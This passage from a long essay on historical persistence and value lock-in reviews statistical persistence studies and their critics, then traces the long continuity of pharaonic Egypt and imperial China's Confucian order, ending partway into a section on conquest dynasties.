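Survival statistics stop counting a state once it falls, but events from its time may still influence people born centuries later. Economists look for such influences in persistence studies. *History Never Really Says Goodbye* (Arroyo Abad and Maurer, 2021) uses the term for statistical work that tries to establish whether something in the past caused later economic or political differences. Some of these studies concern values, such as trust in neighbours or hostility to minorities.

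### Surviving institutions and statistical traces

An institution survives if people still fill its roles and follow its rules, whereas an event leaves a statistical trace if groups that went through it differ on average, much later, from groups that did not. These differences can last even if people have forgotten the event and the institutions behind it are gone. For example, economists have studied the lasting effects of China's civil-service examinations, which no longer exist.

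The same event can lead to both a surviving practice and a trace. According to Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), people in the Bavarian town of Deggendorf attacked the local Jewish community in 1337, and the town celebrated the attack every year until 1968, a practice that survived for more than 600 years. If people in Deggendorf were also more hostile to Jews in 1930 than people in similar towns with no such past, that difference would be a trace.

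A trace is a difference between groups, so it can persist while the value itself changes everywhere. Suppose people in one region score 1.0 on a scale of trust in 1900, and people in another score 1.4. If the scores rise to 2.0 and 2.4 by 2000, the gap is still 0.4, even though each region's score has risen by 1.0.

### The slave trade and mistrust in Africa

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked whether the slave trade made the descendants of its victims less trusting. At first, raiders and armies took nearly all the captives, but individuals later began to kidnap, trick and sell people they knew. In the 1840s, a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40 percent of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20 percent. Where even friends and relatives might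 sell them, suspicious people may have fared better than trusting ones and taught their children to be suspicious too.

The data on trust come from a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 African countries, who rated their trust in relatives, neighbours and others from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Nunn and Wantchekon estimated how many slaves traders had shipped from each person's ethnic group between 1400 and 1900, relative to the area of the group's land. They then fitted an equation of this form:

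trust = a + b × slave exports + controls + error

The controls include age, education, occupation, religion and country. The number b is the expected difference in trust between two otherwise similar people whose groups' slave exports differ by one unit. For both slave exports and trust scores, one unit is close to one standard deviation, the typical distance of values from their average. The estimates of b ranged from −0.10 for trust in other ethnic groups to −0.16 for trust in neighbours.

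This correlation could also have arisen because groups that already mistrusted one another sold more slaves. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used an instrument, a variable that affects exposure to an event but should not affect the outcome in any other way. Their instrument was the distance from a group's historical land to the coast, where traders bought slaves. The regions in the sample had little or no overseas trade before the slave trade, so distance from the coast was less likely to have affected trust in other ways. The effects estimated with the instrument were similar or somewhat larger. In Europe and Asia, which had no such slave trade, they found no significant relationship between trust and distance from the coast.

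Nunn and Wantchekon also tried to separate people's values from their surroundings. People who move keep their beliefs but leave their old courts and neighbours behind. The researchers therefore compared the effect of the number of slaves taken from a person's ethnic group with the effect of the number taken from the place where that person now lives. Both mattered, but the effect of the number taken from the ethnic group was at least twice as large.

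### Medieval pogroms and antisemitism in Germany

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Voigtländer and Voth found 325 German towns with a medieval Jewish community and clear records of what happened next. Townspeople in 235 of them carried out a pogrom, or violent mass attack on Jews, between 1348 and 1350, while the other 90 towns had none. Antisemitism rose across Germany again after the First World War, so Voigtländer and Voth could compare the same towns nearly 600 years later.

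| Measure of antisemitism | Towns without a medieval pogrom | Towns with one |
|---|---|---|
| Had a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi share of the vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Had a synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

The first row is based on only 20 pogroms, 19 in the first group of 232 towns and one in the second group of 88. Two more pogroms in the second group would have cut the ratio between the groups' rates from about 7 to about 2.4. But the other measures differ in the same direction, and the differences remained when Voigtländer and Voth compared towns typically about 20 miles apart.

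Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550, and Jews did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. If hostility toward Jews persisted, it did so for generations in places where hardly any lived. Voigtländer and Voth think that parents passed it on to their children, perhaps with help from religious plays and from church sculptures that mocked Jews. They cannot distinguish hostility toward Jews from a hatred of minorities in general.

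Even if the link is real, it poorly predicts what happened in any particular town. The correlation between medieval and 1920s pogroms was 0.17, and 213 of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom had none in the 1920s.

### How large the effects are

While MacAskill was writing *What We Owe the Future*, the Forethought Foundation hired Jaime Sevilla to check seven persistence studies that the book might cite. These included the two studies above and others on subjects such as the plough's influence on gender roles and the medieval Church's influence on psychology. In *Persistence* (2021), Sevilla replicated and extended their analyses and concluded that together the studies provide moderate evidence of long-term effects passed down through families.

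He also pooled the results, using a method he calls naive. The correlational estimates averaged 0.28 standard deviations of outcome per standard deviation of exposure, while the estimates that used natural experiments to identify a cause averaged only 0.11.

The second figure is an effect of 11 percent of a standard deviation. Sevilla's summary describes it as an event causing about 11 percent of the variation in long-term outcomes, which would be much more. Statisticians usually measure variation by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained is the square of the standardized effect, which here is 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.012, or about 1 percent. Even the correlational figure of 0.28 would explain only about 8 percent.

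Nunn and Wantchekon's own figures are similar. Leaving aside differences between countries, their variables together explain 5.4 percent of the variation in trust in neighbours. Slave exports account for 16 to 27 percent of that share, or roughly 1 percent of the total variation.

Suppose one person comes from a group with average exposure to an event and another comes from a group one standard deviation more exposed. If the effect is 0.11 and trust follows a bell curve, the second person will be the less trusting of the two about 53 percent of the time. Small effects on individuals can still matter for whole societies because many personal differences average out across a population.

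Sevilla says he reviewed the seven studies because MacAskill was considering citing them, so they are not a random sample of the field. An author is more likely to consider citing a striking result than a null one. Journal editors may also prefer striking results, so the true average effect could well be smaller than 0.11.

### Could the pattern be geographical noise?

The economist Morgan Kelly has made the most damaging criticism of persistence studies. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred towns may provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Many things also change gradually across a region, as incomes do from northern to southern Italy, and any two such things will tend to be correlated even if neither has affected the other. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three checks for such trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The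 effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results lost statistical significance.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate the problem with an artificial map of 250 towns. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" one, drawn from two unrelated random patterns in which nearby towns tended to have similar values. A standard test should wrongly find a relationship about 5 percent of the time, but it did so in 38 percent of the simulations.

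They then retested 30 published studies. They added a flexible surface to each regression to absorb broad geographical patterns, and allowed for similarities between neighbouring places by grouping them into a few large regions, usually four. Only two of the 30 results stayed significant at the conventional level, a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if there were no effect. Voigtländer and Voth's result had a p-value of 0.07, which is weak but suggestive evidence. Nunn and Wantchekon's had a p-value of 0.58, which is no evidence of an effect.

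Nunn and Wantchekon had anticipated the problem and reported standard errors (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) corrected for the resemblance between neighbours. The correction made almost no difference. But they used a method that Timothy Conley published in 1999, and his later simulations with Kelly show that it can still produce too many false findings when the resemblance extends over long distances.

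Sevilla came to think that one of Kelly's earlier objections to the mistrust study was unfair because it left out respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, about a quarter of the sample. This raised his trust in the study. That defence does not seem to apply to the 2024 test, which used 17,644 respondents, the same number as one of Nunn and Wantchekon's own regressions.

A statistically insignificant result does not show that history had no effect. Conley and Kelly stress this, writing of the legacies of the past that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Controls for location could also absorb part of a real effect, since the slave trade spread inland from the coast.

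### What happened in between

A regression that links 1349 to the 1920s does not show how the influence travelled across the intervening centuries. Arroyo Abad and Maurer list vague mechanisms among the common failings of persistence studies, along with the "compression of history", the misuse of historical sources and a failure to recognize that institutions change. A study that skips several centuries may attribute to a medieval event something that began in 1800.

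*Persistence and Historical Evidence* (2023) makes this kind of criticism of two prominent papers that trace the rise of the Nazi Party to distant historical roots. It argues that econometric, analytical and historical errors undermine their claim that deeply rooted culture and social capital (the networks and trust that help people cooperate) fuelled the party's rise. Votes are an awkward measure of long-standing antisemitism. Voigtländer and Voth prefer the 1928 election to later ones because the party afterwards toned down its antisemitism to attract protest voters. But their evidence on pogroms and deportations does not depend on why people voted.

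### When traces fade

Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn report that tradition persists more among people whose ancestors lived in climates that were stable from one generation to the next. This makes sense if the customs parents pass on are partly rules of thumb that save their children the trouble of working everything out for themselves. A grandparent's advice about when to plant stays useful in a stable climate, but people do better to look for themselves when the climate keeps changing. The statistical support is not strong, however. Conley and Kelly's retests include what appears to be a regression from this study, with 72 observations and a p-value of 0.07.

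Voigtländer and Voth also found that the link between medieval and modern antisemitism was weaker in cities with a tradition of long-distance trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Most of the towns in their sample were small, and few outsiders moved or married into them. Antisemitism therefore lasted mainly in places where it faced little competition from newcomers' attitudes.

Nunn and Wantchekon offer two explanations for the mistrust they found. One is that some societies are stuck, because mistrustful people choose weaker institutions, which make it easier to cheat, and the cheating then justifies the mistrust. The other is that the effect is fading but has not had time to disappear, since the slave trade lasted over 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey. They cite an estimate that the difference in attitudes to government intervention caused by Germany's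 45-year division would take 20 to 40 years to vanish after reunification.

These explanations have very different implications for the far future. Suppose the effect on trust in neighbours is now −0.16. If it halves every century, it will be smaller than 0.0002 in size in a thousand years, but if the societies are stuck, it will still be −0.16. A single survey can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to measure the same gap at several dates. Sevilla considers it an open question whether such effects usually stay constant, shrink or grow.

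### What a trace can reveal about lock-in

A well-established trace would be evidence of path dependence, and of families passing down values without any ruler or court to enforce them, but not of lock-in as *AGI and Lock-in* defines it, which requires a large fall in uncertainty about the long-run outcome. If the slave trade explains 1 percent of the variance in how far people trust their neighbours, knowing everything about it would narrow the range of likely answers for a given person by only about half a percent.

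Weak traces are not good evidence against lock-in either. Persistence studies compare groups that an event affected with groups that it affected less or not at all. If a past event had fixed a value for all of humanity, there would be no such comparison group, and a persistence study could not detect the effect.

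## Pharaonic Egypt: continuity through kingship, temple and artistic rules

Plato thought Egypt had fixed its art by law and kept it unchanged for 10,000 years. He says so in the *Laws* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1926), a dialogue from the mid-fourth century BCE about how to found a good city. An Athenian speaker complains that almost every state lets poets teach children whatever tunes they like. In Egypt, he says, the authorities long ago chose the good tunes and postures, posted a list of them in the temples, and forbade painters and musicians to add anything.

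Plato's Athenian insists that he means 10,000 years literally. He thinks that education means training children to feel pleasure and pain at the same things as their wisest elders, so fixing the songs is a way of fixing the values. He knows people enjoy novelty but thinks this has little power over forms they consider sacred. This is an early theory of value lock-in, and Egypt is a good test of it because it has the best claim to the longest ideological continuity on record.

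### Was Egyptian art really fixed?

The earliest known work in the mature Egyptian style is the Narmer Palette, a carved stone slab from about 3000 BCE that shows King Narmer defeating his enemies. So the style was about 2,650 years old when Plato wrote, not 10,000, though he was right that it was old and stable. Narmer's head and legs appear in profile, while his eye and shoulders face the viewer. The figures stand on horizontal baselines, and more important people are larger. According to *Grid Systems in Visual Art*, artists used the main features of this style for more than three thousand years.

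Egyptian artists used guidelines to keep the proportions of their figures constant. In the Old Kingdom, they drew lines at the knee, armpit, hairline and other points. By the Eleventh Dynasty, around 2100 BCE, they were drawing a grid with 18 squares between the soles of a standing figure and its hairline. The knee fell on the sixth line and the join of the neck and shoulders on the sixteenth. A craftsman could scale the grid to a figure of any size. Small errors were also less likely to build up over the generations than if each artist had simply copied the previous one's figures.

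The proportions still changed. In the middle of the Eighteenth Dynasty, around 1400 BCE, the small of the back moved up from the eleventh line to the twelfth, and the shoulders narrowed from six squares to five. By the Twenty-fifth Dynasty, around 700 BCE, artists had switched to a grid with 21 squares between the soles and the upper eyelid. The Egyptologist Gay Robins thinks they wanted easier arithmetic. A figure's arm was supposed to measure one cubit, or six palms. It covered five squares on the old grid, which made each square 1.2 palms, and six on the new grid, which made each square one palm. In *Proportion and Style in Ancient Egyptian Art* (1994), Robins argues that innovation played a significant part in Egyptian art, despite its unchanging appearance.

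Archaeologists have not found the law that Plato describes, and *Strictly ballroom* (Rutherford, 2013) considers his picture of Egyptian music and dance partly a fiction. Religious belief may have done more than any law to preserve the images. Egyptians thought that a picture made what it showed happen in the world of the gods, so a dead man whose table was drawn without a loaf would have no bread in the afterlife. VIVA's *Introduction to Ancient Egypt* says that Egyptians actively resisted changing standard images because of this belief. *You shall be in wonder when you hear* (Meneguzzi and Brunhara, 2022) likewise suggests that Plato's praise comes closer to the truth if one considers what Egyptian art was for.

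### What lasted, and for how long

Almost 3,500 years, or about 140 generations, passed between the first kings of a united Egypt and the last dated hieroglyphic inscription. The early dates in the table are approximate.

| Period | Dates | Who ruled |
|---|---|---|
| Early Dynastic Period and Old Kingdom | 3100–2180 BCE | Kings of a united Egypt |
| First Intermediate Period | 2180–2050 BCE | Rival kings in the north and south |
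| Middle Kingdom | 2050–1650 BCE | Kings of a united Egypt |
| Second Intermediate Period | 1650–1550 BCE | The Hyksos, from the Levant, in the north; Egyptian kings in the south |
| New Kingdom | 1550–1070 BCE | Kings of a united Egypt with an empire abroad |
| Third Intermediate Period | 1070–664 BCE | Several dynasties, some of Libyan descent, then kings from Kush, in what is now Sudan |
| Late Period | 664–332 BCE | Kings from Sais in the Nile Delta, then Persians, with Egyptian kings between two Persian conquests |
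| Ptolemaic Period | 332–30 BCE | Alexander the Great and his successors, then the Ptolemies, a Macedonian Greek dynasty |
| Roman Period, to the last dated hieroglyphs | 30 BCE–394 CE | Roman emperors |

Besides the rules of formal art, four things lasted for most of this time:

- Divine kingship: the king was the god Horus on earth and the link between the gods and humanity.
- The duty to uphold *maat*, or right order, which covered truth and justice as well as the regular working of nature. Later temple reliefs show kings offering the gods a small figure of Maat, who was also a goddess.
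- Temple ritual. Priests washed, dressed and fed the statue of the god every day. In theory only the king could do this, so the priests acted as his deputies and the temple walls showed him doing the work.
- The hieroglyphic script. In everyday life, scribes used quicker scripts, the last of which was demotic.

These things supported one another. The ritual required a king, at least in the scenes on temple walls, and the king relied on it to show that he was upholding maat. But they did not all begin at the same time, and the written evidence for maat dates from some centuries after Narmer.

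### Who kept it going

The Egyptologist John Baines and the archaeologist Norman Yoffee argue that such orders survived because a small ruling elite controlled "high culture", the art, rituals and luxuries it produced for its own benefit. As Van Buren and Richards summarize the theory in their *Introduction* to *Order, Legitimacy, and Wealth in Ancient States*, rulers presented the social hierarchy as part of the order of the cosmos and spent the surplus they took from commoners on displaying it. A high culture can survive a political collapse only if some of the people who understand it survive. The main threat is a competing order that emerges while the old one weakens.

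The Egyptian elite was tiny. Heller quotes John Baines and Norman Yoffee's estimate that the Old Kingdom had perhaps 500 high officials in a country of a million people or more. Whether other Egyptians shared the elite's values is harder to tell, since most left no writing. Richardson and Moreno García describe strong kingship as a façade and ask whether practices rooted in the wider society challenged the court's values.

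Baines uses the term *decorum* for the rules about what people could show, and where. Officials in the Old Kingdom, for instance, decorated their tombs with scenes of farming and feasting but not with pictures of gods. *Restricted knowledge, hierarchy, and decorum* (Baines 1990) links decorum closely with secrecy. Members of the elite boasted of their access to restricted knowledge while hiding its content, and some held the title "keeper of secrets". Secrecy probably slowed change because few people could see, and therefore alter, the most sacred images and texts, and those few had reason to protect knowledge that set them apart.

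Scribes learned to write by copying old texts. In the thirteenth century BCE, pupils practised on works about 700 years old, including a satire of every trade except the scribe's. The language of these works was already old-fashioned, but priests kept using a form of it for temple inscriptions into Roman times.

Historians have used a papyrus listing the gifts of Ramesses III, who died around 1155 BCE, to estimate that temples also held about a third of Egypt's farmland. After priests offered food to a god, it went to the priests and temple staff, so many families had a direct interest in continuing the ritual.

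Egypt's deserts made invasion difficult. No foreign dynasty ruled any large part of the country for about its first 1,450 years, which gave its institutions a long time to develop without a conqueror's interference. But isolation can't explain why the pharaonic order continued under later Hyksos, Kushite, Persian, Macedonian and Roman rulers.

### Three periods of disunity

Egypt was divided for much of the three Intermediate Periods, which together lasted about 640 years. But the rival rulers mostly fought over who should be king rather than whether to have one.

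Archaeological evidence from the First Intermediate Period shows that people used the cemeteries without interruption and, if anything, spent more on their burials than before. Later Egyptian literature, however, depicts the period as a time of chaos, when the poor grew rich and the rich grew poor. After reunification, the early Middle Kingdom's rulers deliberately continued Old Kingdom traditions and built pyramids.

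In the Second Intermediate Period, the Hyksos kings adopted Egyptian royal titles. A scribe copied the Rhind Papyrus, the best-known Egyptian mathematical text, in the thirty-third year of a Hyksos king named Apepi, and he says his source was written in a Middle Kingdom reign. This mathematical knowledge survived under a foreign dynasty because somebody was still training scribes, as Baines and Yoffee's theory would predict.

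The Third Intermediate Period lasted longest, and at one point at least four men claimed to be king. Around 730 BCE, Piye, king of Kush, invaded from the south and defeated them. On his victory monument he boasts that he kept three of the four out of his palace because they were uncircumcised and ate fish, which made them impure. By then a conqueror from outside Egypt could claim to follow Egyptian rules better than the kings he had beaten.

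### Akhenaten's reform

The pharaoh Akhenaten, who reigned from about 1353 to 1336 BCE, made the most serious attempt to change the order from within. He promoted the Aten, the sun disc, above all other gods. He built a new capital, withdrew support from other cults, and sent men to hack the name of the god Amun off monuments throughout the country. His artists abandoned the usual proportions of the human body and gave him a long face, wide hips and a drooping belly.

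Even Akhenaten kept much of the old system. He used royal titles, wrote in hieroglyphs and claimed to live by maat. He changed who counted as a god and made himself even more important as the link between the Aten and humanity.

The reform collapsed within a few years of Akhenaten's death. After one or two intervening reigns, Tutankhamun came to the throne as a child. According to an inscription in his name, the temples had fallen into ruin and the gods had stopped answering prayers. It also describes how he restored the temples' income and appointed new priests from prominent families. Later kings pulled down Akhenaten's buildings and left him out of their lists of past rulers.

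This is evidence of resilience, but the order was also vulnerable, because the king was supposed to be in charge of its central cults and could therefore shut them down. The reversal was easy partly because it came so soon, when many people still remembered the old rituals and wanted their incomes back. If Akhenaten had reigned for 60 years and left an adult heir who shared his beliefs, few such people might have remained. We can't know whether worship of the old gods would have resumed anyway.

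### Revivals and foreign pharaohs

Egyptian kings and officials often revived the styles of much earlier periods. The most striking examples come from the Kushite and Saite dynasties, between about 750 and 525 BCE. The temple of the Kushite king Taharqo has a scene of a Libyan chief's family watching the pharaoh defeat their people. The same family, with the same personal names, appears in the temple of Sahura, an Old Kingdom king who ruled about 1,800 years earlier, so Taharqo's scene can't record an event from his own reign. Under the Saite kings, a Theban official named Ibi copied scenes from the tomb of another Ibi, a provincial governor who lived about 1,600 years earlier.

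Like other revivals, these are evidence that some of the old practices had lapsed. A lapse was not always permanent in Egypt, because the models survived in stone and scribes could still read the writing on them.

Foreign rulers adopted the kingship because it was useful to them. After the Persian king Cambyses conquered Egypt in 525 BCE, an Egyptian official named Udjahorresnet composed a pharaonic name for him, which gave him a local claim to the throne, and persuaded him to clear squatters out of a temple. The Ptolemies made a similar exchange on a larger scale. The decree on the Rosetta Stone, from 196 BCE, lists the tax relief that Ptolemy V gave the temples. In return, the priests agreed to set up statues of him and worship them.

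By a rough count from the table, the order survived eight changes of regime before it ended. With an even chance of surviving each one, it would have had a 1 in 256 chance of surviving all eight. This suggests that something protected it, though luck may also have helped.

But the order governed less and less. The Ptolemies ruled from Alexandria and conducted most government business in Greek. According to Plutarch, Cleopatra, the last Ptolemaic ruler, was the first to learn Egyptian. Temple reliefs show the emperor Augustus as a pharaoh making offerings to the gods. But the historian Cassius Dio reports that when Augustus was in Egypt, he refused to visit the sacred Apis bull, saying he was used to worshipping gods, not cattle. Most later emperors never went to Egypt.

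From 332 BCE onward, the most powerful people in Egypt were not guided by maat in any way we can detect. If only the values of the most powerful count, the continuity lasted nearly 2,800 years at most, with interruptions, rather than 3,500, which is still a very long time.

### Who could have an afterlife?

Beliefs could also change while the old texts remained in use. The best-known example is the supposed "democratization" of the afterlife after the Old Kingdom.

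Masons carved spells in the pyramid of King Unas, who died around 2323 BCE, to bring him back to life and help him ascend to the sky. Egyptologists call these and similar spells from other royal tombs the Pyramid Texts. Some time after the Old Kingdom ended, similar spells, many of them new, began to appear on the coffins of wealthy people who were not royal. In many of these spells, known as the Coffin Texts, the dead person becomes an "Osiris", a form of the god of the dead, as kings had before.

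Many scholars concluded that when royal power collapsed, subjects claimed an afterlife previously reserved for kings. If so, values changed in a major way within a religion that appeared continuous.

Smith (2009), in *Democratization of the Afterlife*, argues that the afterlife was never democratized, because officials already had these privileges in the Old Kingdom. A scene in the tomb of the official Kagemni shows a priest reading "numerous glorifications", the spells that were believed to turn a dead person into a spirit who could join the gods. In his tomb, the scribe Ankhudja claims to be "an excellent spirit who knows his utterances". Kings and their subjects also used the same standard list of more than ninety offerings, and the earliest known copy comes from a private tomb. Smith concludes that the change was in practice, as people who had relied on priests to recite the spells, or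 on papyrus copies that have since perished, began to have them written on their coffins.

Hays, in *The death of the Democratisation of the Afterlife*, thinks scholars can now treat the old theory as obsolete. Smith is more cautious about what replaces it. Few of the actual spells survive from non-royal burials of the Old Kingdom, and scholars dispute the dates of several. No one knows what share of the population could benefit from the spells in either period. Smith argues that no new group gained access, which is compatible with most farmers never having had it.

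He also warns that religious ideas can change while the words stay the same. One Pyramid Text spell reappears on later coffins under the title "Proceeding to Heliopolis and receiving offerings there", although the spell mentions neither the city nor any offerings. Somebody had given it a new meaning, but anyone who compared only the words of the spell would find almost perfect continuity.

### The end of the tradition

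No single event ended the pharaonic order. Its money, its patrons and its experts disappeared over several centuries.

The Romans took control of much of the temples' land soon after they conquered Egypt, which left the priests dependent on the government. Emperors continued to fund temple building, but much less after the second century CE. The last emperor named in the reliefs of the great temple at Esna is Decius, who died in 251. Temples in many places were therefore already poor before the empire became Christian.

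Christianity then provided the competing order that is the main threat in Baines and Yoffee's theory. Earlier conquerors had been willing to appear as pharaohs, since they could add Egypt's gods to their own. A Christian emperor could not make offerings to Isis, even in a picture, without denying his own religion. In 391, Theodosius I banned sacrifices and visits to temples in Egypt, where much of the population was by then Christian.

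The last dated hieroglyphs come from Philae, an island on Egypt's southern border. On August 24, 394 AD, a man named Nesmeterakhem carved a short text beside a figure of the Nubian god Mandulis and dedicated it "for all time and eternity", as Nile Scribes' *Hunting for Hieroglyphs at Philae* (2019) translates it. The signs are rough, and according to *Philae Last*, the Egyptologist F. Ll. Griffith thought nobody could have understood the carver's name and titles without the demotic version underneath.

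In the demotic text, Nesmeterakhem describes himself as a temple scribe and the son of a priest of Isis. He dates his work to "year 110", counting from the accession of Diocletian, who had abdicated in 305. Egyptians had traditionally counted the years of the reigning pharaoh, but the emperor in 394 was Theodosius, and no priest could plausibly have presented him as a pharaoh.

The cult at Philae lasted longer than the others because it had patrons outside the empire. Pearse's *The Last Hieroglyph* quotes an ancient account of a treaty between a Roman commander and peoples from beyond the southern border, who regularly borrowed the statue of Isis and returned it. The commander had the treaty ratified in the temple. The emperor Justinian closed the temple around 536.

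The script had meanwhile become harder to learn. Priests in the Ptolemaic and Roman periods expanded the number of hieroglyphic signs from under a thousand to several thousand, which made their knowledge more exclusive but also easier to lose. Egyptian Christians wrote their language in Coptic, an alphabet based mainly on Greek letters, and did not need the old signs. Once the last families of priests stopped teaching the script to their children, nobody could read the surviving inscriptions until Champollion deciphered the script in 1822.

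## Imperial China: institutions that outlived their conquerors

China's scholars, unlike Egypt's priests, never stopped teaching their oldest books. A boy preparing for the civil service examinations in 1900 memorized texts more than 2,000 years old. He hoped to serve an emperor whose title dated from 221 BCE, when the king of Qin, who had conquered the other Chinese states, began to call himself *huangdi*, or emperor. The last emperor abdicated in February 1912.

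For most of the time between, emperors governed through officials whom they could promote, move and dismiss, rather than through lords who inherited their lands. From the Han dynasty (202 BCE to 220 CE) onward, rulers justified themselves in the language of a canon associated with Confucius (551–479 BCE), who taught respect for parents, proper ritual and rule by good example. The examinations began only in 605, under the Sui dynasty, and ended in 1905.

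Most emperors' reigns were too short to explain why the imperial order lasted. The reigns that Haywood and colleagues studied had a half-life of 10 years, so about a quarter of emperors reached their twentieth year of rule and about one in 64 reached their sixtieth. Emperors who took the throne young did not rule longer than those who took it old. Only about half of China's 282 emperors left office naturally.

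### From the Hundred Schools to one canon

MacAskill uses China as his example of values that became hard to change after a period of openness. In a passage that Crooked Timber quotes, he compares China's philosophical culture during the Hundred Schools of Thought, an era that began around the sixth century BCE, to molten glass that could take many shapes. By the Song dynasty (960–1279), he writes, the glass had cooled, and ideological change was still possible but much harder.

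There were far fewer than a hundred schools, and perhaps only the Confucians and the Mohists had organized students. Mohists wanted people to care as much about strangers as about themselves, while Confucians put duties to parents and rulers first. The thinkers later called Legalists trusted in strict laws and heavy punishments.

Legalist ideas guided the Qin state that unified China, and its government burned rival books and executed scholars. But according to Eno (2010), in *The Fortunes of Confucianism During the Early Han*, later historians exaggerated the persecution, and Confucians kept a precarious place at the Qin court. The dynasty lasted only 15 years, though an observer in 215 BCE might reasonably have thought that Legalism was locked in.

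The early Han court was no friendlier to Confucians. It favoured a mixture of Daoist beliefs and Legalist policies, which it presented through Confucian ritual. According to a history from the first century BCE, when a Confucian named Yuan Gu told the empress dowager that a Daoist classic was the words of a servant, she had him locked in a pigpen to fight a boar.

By the usual account, Emperor Wu (r. 141–87 BCE) then made Confucianism the state doctrine. In 136 BCE the court based official education on the classics that Confucians promoted, as Facts and Details' *Confucianism During the Qin Dynasty* describes. The historian Liang Cai thinks the Confucians' victory came later. Her chapter *Minority as the Protagonists* lists 141 people who reached the highest offices under Wu and traces the backgrounds of 77. She counts only six Confucians, compared with twelve under Emperor Xuan, who reigned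 for less than half as long.

Cai attributes the rise of Confucian officials to a witch hunt. In 91 BCE, a courtier convinced Emperor Wu that black magic was making him ill. The purge that followed killed tens of thousands of people, including the crown prince, and wiped out the families who had dominated the court. According to the University of Arkansas' summary of her argument, *Historian Argues Confucianism Emerged After Reign of Emperor Wu*, men from obscure backgrounds took their places, some of them committed to the Confucian classics. Historians still dispute when Confucian supremacy began. Liu (2024), in *On the Supremacy of Confucianism and the Periodization of Confucian Classics Learning*, challenges another scholar's view that it began only under Emperor Cheng, who came to the throne in 33 BCE.

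MacAskill follows Cai in his endnotes, and her account supports his case. If the Confucians rose because of a purge that nobody planned for their benefit, the outcome was path dependent. Scott Alexander suggests in his *Book Review* of MacAskill that another philosopher who fought a little harder around 100 BC might have changed the next 2,000 years of Chinese history. That may overstate how different China would have been under a rival school. An emperor who governed millions of farmers through appointed officials had reason to favour any doctrine that taught obedience and duty, so a rival school might have had to teach something similar to win.

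### How much Confucianism changed

Chinese culture became rigid very slowly, if at all. After the Han dynasty fell in 220, China split into rival states for most of the next four centuries, and Buddhism and Daoism won popular followings and the support of emperors. The Confucian revival began in the mid-ninth century and peaked in the eleventh, according to The Philosopher's *Confucianism and the Three Timeless Truths Part II* (2022). So about a thousand years passed between the Confucians' success at the Han court and the period in which MacAskill considers the culture rigid.

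The thinkers who revived Confucianism also changed it. Partly in answer to Buddhism, they developed a theory of *li*, the principle or structure that they believed runs through everything. The most influential of them, Zhu Xi (1130–1200), told students to begin with four short texts, the Four Books, before the older Five Classics. The Song court banned his teachings as false learning in the 1190s, but within about 120 years they were the official interpretation of Confucianism.

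The moral rules called Confucian changed over time. Widows in the Tang dynasty (618–907) often remarried, but the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1912) governments gave public honours to widows who refused to. Chik (2022) describes even the classics as a heritage that many groups shared before the Han and that Confucians then made their own. Any detailed account of what Confucians believed is therefore true of a much shorter period than the one in which China had a Confucian government.

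Confucius expected some change. What We Owe The Future quotes a saying in its endnotes in which he observes that each dynasty adopted its predecessor's ceremonies and amended them in known ways, and concludes that the future can be known even a hundred generations ahead. At 25 years per generation, his forecast extends to about 2021. MacAskill admires this as an early insight into how predictable moral influence can be. But over a hundred generations, small amendments can accumulate until little of the original remains.

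In the Crooked Timber post, the philosopher Eric Schliesser objects that MacAskill neglects institutions. The Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when China had no single ruler. Schliesser thinks the absence of empire helps a variety of values to survive, though he doesn't consider it the only cause. On his view, China's values became fixed partly because one state conquered the others. The success of Buddhism and Daoism after the Han dynasty fell in 220 fits this well. The Song period fits it less well, because MacAskill thinks ideological change had become difficult by then, even though the dynasty had powerful rivals on its borders and later lost the north to one of them. However, the Song government had greatly expanded the examinations.

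### A stake in the canon

The examinations gave millions of families a practical reason to want the canon kept. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015) describes the system under the Qing. At least two million men registered for each round of entry-level examinations, which mainly tested the Four Books and Five Classics, and about 30,000 passed. Those who passed were exempt from taxes and corporal punishment and got paid work as teachers, secretaries or managers of local affairs. Provincial and national examinations then led to government posts. More than 90 percent of the dynasty's 4,200 key officials held the highest degree.

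A son could not inherit his father's degree, so each generation of an ambitious family had to learn the canon again. In principle almost any man could compete, at any age and as many times as he liked. By one estimate, based on a single region, 30 to 40 percent of households owned enough land to support a candidate for the lowest degree, and clans often paid for promising boys from poorer homes. To keep the contest fair, the government had clerks recopy every essay so that examiners could not recognize the handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu province for selling degrees.

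A family that has paid for ten years of a son's lessons has a reason to defend the canon, whether or not anyone in the family believes it. If he fails the examinations, he can try again as long as the court keeps the same books, but the family loses most of what it spent if the court replaces them. The examinations are therefore strong evidence that people reproduced the texts accurately, but weaker evidence that they lived by them.

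Huang and Yang (2022), in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, argue that the examinations also helped China's rulers stay in power longer than Europe's, while the country's institutions stayed much the same. But Haywood and colleagues found a single pattern of reign lengths across more than two millennia, both before and after the examinations were introduced, which fits poorly with this argument. The examinations may have protected the system more than they protected particular emperors.

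### Why conquerors kept the system

A conquest dynasty is one founded in China by conquerors from outside the Chinese state. The main ones were the Liao, Jin, Yuan and Qing. Their founders could have abolished the whole institutional order, but each kept most of it.

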